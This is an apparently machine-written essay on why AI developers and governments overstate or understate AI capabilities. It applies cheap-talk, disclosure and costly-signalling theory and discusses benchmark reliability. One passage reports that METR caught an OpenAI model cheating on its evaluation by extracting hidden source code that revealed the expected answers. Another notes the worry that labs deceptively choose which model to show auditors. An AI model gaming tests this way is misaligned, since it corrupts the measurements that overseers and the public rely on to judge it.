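# Why states and developers overstate or understate AI capabilities, and how to discount their claims

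## What is claimed about AI capability, by whom and to whom

Most public statements about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do come from parties with a stake in them: the companies that train the systems, the governments that host or buy from those companies, and the armed forces that hope to use the systems. Investors, regulators and foreign governments act on these statements, usually knowing less than the speaker does. Speakers may overstate or understate capabilities when they gain from doing so. The same company may want to impress shareholders and reassure a regulator. States were similarly tempted to misrepresent their bombers and missiles in the twentieth century. AI adds a further difficulty because a model is a file of numbers, and satellites cannot photograph its capabilities.

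### Frontier models and their measurement

A developer is a company or state body that trains AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that perform it.

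Capability here means what an AI system can do when competent people try to get the best out of it. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score models. For example, GPQA-Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four answer choices each, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps.

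Two honest testers can publish different scores for the same model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tried several prompts and settings on the open model gpt-oss and got scores from 74 to 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which has so few questions that chance could explain the spread. Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

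*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a still larger effect. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points on the same questions. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

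The computing budget during a test has a similar influence. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a larger allowance gives a model more room to reason, try things and correct itself. A study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), raised the allowance on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from the customary 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores rose by about 12 points on average, but the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the customary allowance can already reach 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a tester who keeps using an older budget may miss some of the recent progress.

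Benchmark scores also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.733 on 15 customer-service tasks and 0.867 when rerun under an identical configuration, a difference of two tasks. Scoring software can introduce further errors. A length limit can cut a response off before the answer appears, and two programs for extracting answers can give different marks to the same text (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026). The ranking of models can also depend on the scaffold used. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a wide margin of error, to 0.85 on another benchmark.

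METR, a research organisation, estimates AI models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Its estimates for existing models also changed when it enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026.

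Outside tests like this one depend on the developer's cooperation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

Developers' own scores still have value on the simplest tests. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for top models with its own runs and found no significant differences. But GPQA is one of the easiest benchmarks to reproduce, so the result does not carry over to long tasks where the scaffold matters. On those tasks, cheating and leaked test questions raise scores, but many common mistakes, such as a short budget, a clumsy scaffold or a faulty connection to the model, lower them. An outside score somewhat below the developer's is therefore weak evidence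 that the developer exaggerated.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about results concern what a model can do now. Outsiders can check some of these claims but not others, even when they come from the same company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Outsiders with access could later rerun such tests. Anthropic also reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with the model, a figure that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

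Claims about inputs concern chips, compute and cost. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's Stargate Project, which has pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years. These claims are easier to check in principle, because data centres and chip purchases leave physical and financial traces. But a listener must still infer capability from the inputs. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, so the size of the training run is a poorer guide to capability than it was.

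Nobody can check a prediction of when an AI capability will exist until the date arrives. Bengio and colleagues regard a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030, and note that even developers often cannot predict how new capabilities will emerge. A developer does know its own plans and latest unpublished results, so its forecast deserves some extra attention, but much less than its account of a finished test.

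Claims about a rival differ from other kinds because the speaker is describing somebody else's secrets. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington could have useful talks with Beijing on AI "because we are in the lead". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported the remark alongside an admission by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its V4 model trailed the best American systems by some months. Bessent's remark is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice, cannot be checked and binds nobody. Some claims are of more than one kind. The US intelligence assessment of March 2026 described Beijing as aiming to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030, which is a claim about both a rival and the future.

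### Misstatement, error and the pull of the audience

Private information is what the claimant knows about its own capability and the listener does not. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven sources of this imbalance between developers and outsiders. They include the model itself, the training data, internal documents, and the logs of how people use the system. They also include compute, because an outsider who has every document may still be unable to afford the tests.

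A claimant overstates an AI system's capability by claiming more than it believes the system can do, and understates it by claiming less. Suppose a developer believes its model can solve 60 percent of a set of programming problems. If it announces 75 percent, it overstates, and if it announces 45 percent, it understates. If it announces 60 percent but the model would have solved 75 percent with a better scaffold, it has made an honest error. Outsiders cannot observe what the developer believes. At most, they can compare the claim with a later measurement, and the test results above show that the two can easily differ without any deceit.

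Readers can often work out whether a claimant would prefer to overstate or understate a capability. That depends on the audience, meaning a group whose reaction the claimant cares about. In the table, "up" marks an incentive to overstate the capabilities of the claimant's own side and "down" an incentive to understate them, unless the entry names something else. For a state body, "investors" covers whoever supplies the money, such as a legislature, and "regulators" covers anyone able to restrict the body, including foreign export-control offices and partners in an arms agreement.

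| Claimant | Investors | Customers | Regulators | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Up, to raise money | Up, to win sales | Down on dangerous abilities, up on safeguards | Up, to win foreign contracts | Down to hide its plans, up to discourage pursuit |
| Its government | Up, to attract capital; rival up, to justify spending | Up, to promote national products | Down, if a limit would bind | Up, to keep them aligned | Up to deter, down to avoid alarm |
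| Rival government | Up, to back its own companies | Up, to offer another supplier | Down, to avoid tighter export controls | Up, to draw partners in | Up to deter, down to avoid alarm |
| Chip seller | Up, on future demand | Up, on performance | Down on what its exports add, up on foreign substitutes | Up, to win orders | Up, where the adversary is also a buyer |
| Military service | Rival up, to justify budgets | Little pull | Down on autonomy and failures | Up, to reassure | Up to deter, down to keep surprise |

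The entries are inferences from each party's interests, and an incentive to overstate or understate capabilities doesn't prove that anyone did so. The chip sellers' row is the most speculative. The Cipher Brief reports that the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. A seller seeking such clearance benefits if officials believe the chip adds little to what China could build or buy anyway, whether or not the seller ever makes that argument.

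Other cells have firmer support. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer may attract regulators' attention if it admits to running models with little human supervision, and that competitors could speed up if they learn that it has shifted a lot of compute to internal research. They also see a motive for candour, since a developer that wants officials' trust has to share some information with them. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that both states and developers have reasons to stay silent about AI in military and diplomatic work. States want to conceal which tasks they give to AI and how they test it, and hiding those uses makes them look weaker than they are. Developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep failures quiet, which makes the technology look better than it is.

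Companies sometimes disclose little about their AI products because they lack the information, not because they want to hide it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), companies selling AI to American public agencies said they often could not answer an agency's questions because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training data. They also worried about competitors reading their disclosures.

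Claimants cannot confine a claim to one audience. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as part of American state power, although a private firm built it. A developer's press release for customers may therefore raise an adversary's estimate of a government's capabilities, even if that government had no part in writing it.

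### Why a rival cannot simply look

A rival can run its own tests on a published model, but the strongest models may not be published. Developers use new models internally before release, for programming and for AI research itself. Anthropic says its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that even domestic regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) infers from this that a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing. A foreign government has less legal power over the developer than a domestic regulator has, though it may learn more through spying. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that with unreleased Chinese models, the true gap may be smaller or larger than public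 comparisons suggest.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster if the leader outruns progress in safety. When a firm's advances stay hidden until deployment, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism requires only that each side learns of the other's advances late.

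Even someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could measure only what it does with their own scaffold and budget. The owner may have better tools, more chips and months of practice with the system, and on some tasks those advantages raise scores by ten points or more. An observer without the weights would know even less about what the model can do.

Rivals, regulators and investors often have to rely on what the claimant says. The claimant knows the most but also has interests that may affect the claim, so a careful listener should neither accept it outright nor dismiss it. How much weight it deserves depends on what is claimed, who is claiming it and who the audience is.

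## What free statements can and cannot convey

Cheap talk, such as Bessent's remark about the American lead in AI, can be informative if a false statement would hurt the speaker as well as the listener. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of an airline that pays pilots more than stewards. An applicant who has never flown a plane has little to gain by claiming flight experience, because he would be on board if the plane crashed. If anyone could fly a plane safely, every applicant would claim experience to get the higher pay, and the airline would learn nothing by asking.

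Developers and governments usually fall between these two cases. A company may want customers to think its model is a little better than it is, but it doesn't want to win a contract that the model will visibly fail to carry out.

### Why only vague claims survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker with such mixed motives can convey. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be the true capability of an AI system. The speaker knows x, while the listener initially considers every value equally likely. After hearing the speaker, the listener chooses an action, such as how much to invest, and does best if the action equals x. The speaker wants the action to equal x + b, where b is the speaker's bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal.

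Suppose the speaker wants the listener to overestimate its system by b = 0.1, and the listener takes numbers at face value. A speaker whose system is at 0.5 will then announce 0.6. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, the speaker will announce 0.7, and it can offset any other fixed correction in the same way. Some information can still get through, because a claim can be meaningful without being precise, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If the listener recognises only a few broad claims, the next one up may exaggerate by more than the speaker wants, which gives the speaker a reason not to make it.

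Take two messages, "low" for any x below some cut t and "high" for any x above it. A listener who hears "low" knows only that x lies between 0 and t, and so acts on the midpoint, t/2. A listener who hears "high" acts on (1 + t)/2. A speaker whose x is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise speakers just to one side of the cut would switch. The speaker's ideal at the cut, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

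t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the listener acts on 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A speaker at 0.25 would like the listener to act on 0.35. Saying "high" overshoots that by 0.30, while saying "low" undershoots it by only 0.20, so the speaker admits that its system is weak even though it wants the listener to overrate the system.

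The same reasoning applies at every cut when there are more messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. L can be positive only if 2N(N−1)b < 1, which is the condition for N distinguishable messages. At b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the speaker can use at most two. At b = 0.25, it reaches 1 for two messages, so the speaker can convey nothing when b is 0.25 or more.

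| Bias b | Most messages possible | Where the cuts fall | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.18 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the listener's average squared error. Even a small bias greatly limits what the listener can learn. If the speaker wants the listener to overrate the system by a tenth of the scale, the listener's typical error is still more than half of what it would be if they had heard nothing.

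The speaker loses too: at b = 0.1 its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the listener knew the truth. A biased speaker would therefore do better on average if it could commit to telling the truth before learning x. This is one reason to submit to outside tests or to send signals that require it to give something up.

At b = 0.1, "low" is more informative than "high" because it places x within the bottom 30 percent of the scale, while "high" leaves 70 percent of it open. The pattern reverses for a speaker who wants the listener to underrate the system. With b = −0.1, the cut moves to 0.7, and "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.7. In both cases, the message that runs against the speaker's bias narrows the range of x more.

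A listener can use this result only if they know which way the speaker is biased. DeepSeek's admission that it trailed the best American systems is informative if the company was mainly trying to impress customers. But if it was also trying to persuade Washington that export controls need no tightening, the admission served its interests and conveys only vague information.

The figures in the table are upper limits. Every such game also has an outcome in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker, knowing this, says anything. Farrell and Rabin think that outcome is implausible when the two share a language and have no conflict of interest over sharing the truth, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would in advance prefer the outcome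 with the most messages. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the original proof that these outcomes exist, without changing the theorem.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often still more than the theoretical maximum. They also gave the speaker's role to eight AI models and told them the value of x, the bias b and the payoffs. The models were rarely vague. They mostly reported the truth plus b, and at b = 0.01 about 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knows b can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Vagueness would not have helped them either, because the "listener" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages.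 The experiment therefore can't show what the models would do in a setting that rewards vagueness.

### One claim, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a free public statement can be credible even when neither audience would believe it in private. This can happen when a developer addresses investors and regulators together, because the two audiences pull its claims in opposite directions.

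An invented firm has a model that is either strong or weak. If investors believe the model is strong, the firm gains 6, whether or not they are right. If the regulator believes it, the firm has to carry out audits and other duties, which cost it 4 if the model is strong and 8 if it is weak. The burden might be greater with a weak model because the firm pays for the same audits out of smaller sales.

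In private meetings, both strong and weak firms will claim strength to investors and weakness to the regulator, so neither audience learns anything. In public, a firm must tell both audiences the same thing. A strong firm that claims strength gains 6 and loses 4, so it ends up 2 better off than if it had claimed weakness. A weak firm that claims strength gains 6 and loses 8, so it does better to admit weakness. Both kinds of firm therefore have a reason to be honest in public, and both audiences can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their examples include a firm that wants a high rating for its bonds and low wage demands from its union.

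Public claims are credible only while the reward for claiming strength lies between the two firms' regulatory costs, 4 and 8. If investor enthusiasm raises the reward from 6 to 9, the weak firm gains 1 by claiming strength, so both firms claim to be strong. If the reward falls to 3, the strong firm loses 1 by telling the truth, so both claim to be weak. If regulation costs both firms the same, no reward makes their claims credible.

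Swapping the two firms' costs does even more harm. Suppose regulation takes 8 from the strong firm and 4 from the weak one, while investors still pay 6. The strong firm now prefers to look weak, and the weak firm prefers to look strong. Listeners can't fix this by assuming the opposite of every claim, because the firms would then switch stories. Rules that delay the release of powerful models could well have this effect, since a strong firm has more sales to lose from a delay. Firms may therefore lie even when investors and regulators hear the same claim, so it matters which kind of firm loses more when the regulator believes a boast.

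Adding a second audience can also make a firm's statements less credible to the first. Take the case of a customer who will buy only from a firm with a strong model. A strong firm gains 5 from the sale, but a weak firm that wins it by lying loses 3 when the work goes wrong, so the customer can trust what the firm says in private. If investors also hear the statement and pay 2 for apparent strength, the weak firm still loses 1 by lying, so investors get honest information that they could not have obtained alone. If investors pay 6, the weak firm gains 3 by lying, and the customer can no longer trust the public statement. Similarly, Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if negotiators had to make every diplomatic statement in public, posturing for outsiders might drive out all real content.

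Even when an honest public claim would be credible, the firm may prefer to say nothing. In the first example, if investors assume by default that the model is strong and the regulator assumes it is weak, a silent firm collects 6 and pays for no audits. Speaking honestly would leave a strong firm with 2 and a weak firm with nothing, so both stay silent. Farrell and Gibbons find this result whenever the two audiences' prior beliefs lead them to act on opposite assumptions, each of which suits the speaker. If the regulator instead starts out assuming the model is strong, silence is no longer attractive, because the silent firm bears the regulatory cost anyway.

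### Evidence that a speaker can withhold but not fake

So far we have assumed that the speaker can say anything. Hard evidence is a disclosure that the listener can check, so the speaker can withhold it but not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most theories of communication assume either that disclosures can be checked in this way or that speakers are completely free to lie. Many real claims, such as a benchmark score from an undisclosed scaffold, fall between these two cases.

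When hard evidence is available, silence is informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples who can stay silent about the number inside but cannot lie about it. If the box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and charge more, so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Grossman's argument also applies to a seller with no rivals, which has to disclose because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what it has said.

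Suppose an outside laboratory has tested models from five developers, which scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and will confirm any score that a developer publishes. If all five kept quiet, listeners would credit each with the average, 50. The developers with 70 and 90 therefore publish their scores. The average among the silent developers falls to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The average then falls to 20, and the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and listeners can infer its score from that.

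Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of the argument for a salesman facing a buyer. The buyer treats anything the salesman leaves out with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. If this held for AI, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws, only penalties for lying. But developers withhold a great deal, and the argument's assumptions suggest why.

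Listeners have reason to assume the worst about a developer's silence only when somebody could easily verify the missing claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because "best" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic's report that staff were four times as productive with Mythos is closer to the doctor's boast. A developer that publishes no such figure gives listeners little reason to assume the worst, since the figure would have proved nothing.

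Disclosure also has to do the speaker little harm. Suppose that publishing a score gives competitors information worth 25 points of reputation to the developer. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The one with 50 would be left with 25, less than the 30 that listeners credit to a silent firm, so it keeps quiet along with the two weakest. Listeners then can't tell a middling model from a poor one. By disclosing, an AI developer might lose a research secret, and an armed force might show an enemy which tasks its systems fail at.

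The listener must also know that the evidence exists. Suppose that half of the developers never ran the test, that untested models have the same spread of true ability as tested ones, and that nobody outside can tell who ran it. A developer with a score of 30 or 10 can then stay silent and pass as untested. Listeners credit a silent firm with about 41, well above what either developer would get by publishing. The companies in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that could not answer agencies' questions about another firm's model were, as far as anyone can tell, truthful about not knowing, but a company with bad results could say the same. A developer may even avoid a test so that it has nothing to withhold. Milgrom's proof assumed that the buyer could detect any withholding, and he named uncertainty about how much data the salesman has as a promising extension.

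Milgrom worked out what happens when the buyer can take in only a few results. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. Developers that publish a handful of benchmark scores at a launch invite the same inference. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many results the salesman has, while readers of a launch announcement rarely know whether the developer chose five scores out of six or out of sixty.

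The remaining assumption, that every speaker wants the listener to think the quality high, matters most for AI. A developer asked by a regulator about a dangerous ability wants the opposite, so the regulator can still infer from silence that the model has the ability. Silence is harder to interpret when the listener doesn't know what the speaker wants. Suppose half of the developers with each score want to look strong and half want to look weak, for example to avoid a threshold. Those that want to look strong stay silent if they scored 10 or 30, and those that want to look weak stay silent if they scored 70 or 90. The average among the silent stays at 50, and no developer has a reason to change what it does. The listener's best estimate is therefore the same as before, but extreme scores are now more likely than middling ones. A state that refuses inspections can likewise leave others unsure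 whether it is hiding a weapon or the lack of one.

### Costless statements between adversaries

Hostile states seem the least likely to believe one another's free statements, and according to Trager, many scholars of international relations thought such statements could convey nothing between them. He gives a counterexample from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Bismarck, the German chancellor, had moved no troops and had made no public promise that would embarrass him if he broke it. Trager also thinks the wording was too noncommittal to put Germany's reputation at risk. Yet Russia then expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that his government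 decided against war because of the warning.

Trager explains that a threat is dangerous to make precisely when the other side believes it. A state that thinks another is hostile may look for new allies, build arms, strike first or become unfriendly on unrelated matters. A government that cares a great deal about the issue may risk those reactions, but one that cares little will not. The threat is still free in the technical sense, because the harm to the speaker comes from the listener's response. In Trager's example, a speaker who must pay $100 to send a message is sending a costly signal. If the message is free but leads the listener to take $100 from the speaker, it is cheap talk, even though the speaker loses the same amount.

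Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, find another way enemies can inform each other. In their model, two leaders each choose between a peaceful act and an aggressive one, such as building a new weapon. A few leaders would be aggressive whatever the other did. Fear of those few makes slightly less aggressive leaders act aggressively first, fear of these leaders makes the next group do the same, and without communication everybody ends up aggressive.

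Now suppose each leader first says "hawk" or "dove" without penalty. The most peaceful leaders say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch a trusting opponent off guard. Leaders in between say "hawk", because they care most about knowing what the other will do. Two leaders who both say "hawk" can safely keep the peace, since neither belongs to the group that attacks regardless. If only one says "hawk", both turn aggressive. If both say "dove", the peaceful leaders risk trusting each other, which makes sense only if committed aggressors are rare. As the advantage of attacking first shrinks toward zero, the probability of peace approaches one. A friendly message is still ambiguous, so the theory does not support taking reassurance at face value.

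Both accounts concern intentions. To judge a claim about AI capability, a rival also has to consider how its own response would affect the government making the claim. Suppose a government privately tells a rival that its AI-guided weapons work. The rival may respond by speeding up its own programme or dispersing its forces. If that response would hurt a bluffing government more than a truthful one, the rival has some reason to believe the claim, as in the example of the weak firm that would have been harmed by looking strong. If it would hurt both equally, or hurt the truthful government more by eroding a real advantage, the rival no longer has that reason to believe the claim.

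In Trager's theory, a determined state may also stay silent even when a warning would have prevented a war. It expects the opponent to respond to a warning by preparing, and it would rather fight an unprepared opponent than warn it and hope it gives way. A state with a working weapon can have the same motive to hide it. If it does, it will look from outside like a state without one.

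## Costly signals and demonstrations of capability

A developer or state that wants to be believed can do something that a weaker one could not do, or could do only at a loss. Economists call this a costly signal, although a strong actor may lose very little by sending it.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a signal is credible, using the example of employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Workers fall into two groups, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Education adds nothing to their productivity, but each unit of it costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group only 0.5, in money and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. If they require 1.5 units, a less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1 and so doesn't get the education, while a more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1 and does.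 Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the groups perfectly, because everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

Suppose that being thought strong is worth 10 to an AI developer, and that it can invite outside judges to watch its model solve new programming problems. This costs a strong developer 3 in staff time and computing. A weak developer would have to hire experts to solve the problems in secret, which costs 15. The strong developer gains 7 and the weak one would lose 5, so only the strong one gives the demonstration and the judges can believe what they see. The reward has to lie between the two costs, as it does with public claims heard by both investors and regulators. If the reward rose to 20, a weak developer would gain by cheating, so the judges would need a harder test.

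Now suppose that the developers buy chips instead, at a cost of 8 each. If listeners took the purchase as proof of strength, both developers would gain 2 by buying, so listeners could not tell which was strong. At a cost of 12, neither would buy chips just to impress listeners. No price would let listeners tell the strong developer from the weak one if both face the same cost and the same reward.

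### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to states in 1997 and distinguished two kinds of signal. A state sinks costs when it bears a cost upfront that doesn't affect whether it would later prefer to fight or back down. It ties its hands when it does something, such as making a public threat, that will hurt it only if it is challenged and backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these signals differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. This allows for two more kinds of signal: installment costs, which the state bears later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears upfront but can recover depending on what it does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found examples of all four in AI policy.

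| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Effect of later conduct | Example between states | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Maintaining that base for years | Continuing verification of AI systems |
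| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory. He told them what the threat had cost on a scale from 0 to 10 and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The participants knew the exact cost, which a foreign government would have to estimate.

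These works deal mostly with intentions. In one of CSET's case studies, Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost and as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid a careless race. But intentions can change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then releasing models that did. The delay also left outsiders with less evidence of what Claude could do, because they couldn't test it.

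*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs fail Spence's condition here because an aggressive government would accept any cost that a restrained one would. It has even more to gain from calming its rivals until it has the advantage. Public promises tie a government's hands only while it cares about its reputation, and a government that dominated everyone else might not. The paper presents reducible costs as more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but the assets might have to be enormous. A new administration could also have different aims from the one that sent the signal.

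Capability is easier to signal than intent because a weak model can't imitate a strong model's answers to new problems, whereas an aggressive government can imitate a restrained one. A demonstration also shows what a system can do now, so observers don't have to predict anyone's future choices. Sacrifice therefore matters less, since wasting money may show that a developer is determined or rich, but not that its model works.

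A developer can still back a claim about capability by committing to pay if the claim proves false. Suppose it promises to pay a customer 20 if its system fails an agreed test. A strong system fails one time in ten, so the promise costs its developer 2 on average. A weak system fails eight times in ten, so the average cost is 16. If winning the contract is worth 10, only the strong system's developer gains from making the promise. However, a firm close to bankruptcy might make it even if its system is weak, since it could never pay.

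### What a weaker developer could fake

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) proposes judging signals partly by their "fakeability", or how easily a developer can send one without doing what it stands for. The paper is about whether developers behave well, but the test also suits claims about capability.

If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can test the model on problems of their own choosing. A weaker developer could train its model on the questions in well-known benchmarks, but this would do little for its scores on new tasks. It could also release a lightly altered copy of someone else's model, which would show that it has a capable model but not that it can build one. The evidence comes from what other people find when they run the model. The release proves nothing by itself, and it probably costs a strong developer more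 than a weak one because the strong one has more sales to lose.

Selling access at scale lets customers test a model on work they care about, and those who keep paying presumably find it useful. A weaker developer could still keep customers by secretly passing their requests to a competitor's model, or by charging so little that they tolerate poor results. It could also have people do some of the work if the service were slow, but not if it answered millions of requests within seconds.

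Giving a few selected parties access to a model is weaker evidence of its capabilities than releasing it publicly. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic released a 244-page report on its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology partners. The company said the model was too good at hacking for general release. TPI Media Group reported both alarm and scepticism, and noted that awe of the technology was good for Anthropic's business. The partners could check the claims, but everyone else had to trust Anthropic or those partners.

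In a blind outside test, the testers write new tasks that the developer doesn't see beforehand, so it can't train on the answers. A weaker developer could still route the tasks to its staff or to a competitor's model if it runs the system on its own computers. It could also submit a special version that it doesn't offer to customers. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage raises a related worry about laboratories that deceptively choose which model to show auditors. Testers can rule out help from staff or a competitor's model by running the system themselves, but then the developer has to trust them with its weights. They also need new tasks for each round, because the developer may have recorded the old ones.

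Solving a problem that others chose is good evidence of capability because the developer could not pick an easy one afterwards. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a list of 100 theorems that had challenged people for 20 years to write proofs a computer could check. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed the last item, Fermat's Last Theorem. The model worked from a known proof, so this tested its ability to translate mathematics and fill in the details more than its ability to discover mathematics. A weaker developer with enough money could have hired mathematicians and credited its model. People with the necessary skills existed, since Buzzard was working on the same theorem by a more modern route.

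Large capital spending is the easiest of these signals to fake. Pledges cost little until somebody pays them, and a weak developer can spend borrowed money. Actual purchases can distinguish strong developers from weak ones if only a strong developer earns part of the money back. Suppose chips cost 14, being believed is worth 10, and a strong developer recovers 6 by selling better models. A strong developer that buys the chips gains 2, while a weak one loses 4. But a developer that honestly overrates its prospects will also buy the chips, so the purchase may show only that the developer believes it is strong.

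### A machine-checked proof as evidence

Mathematical proofs have an unusual advantage as demonstrations of capability because their validity does not depend on who wrote them. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the author.

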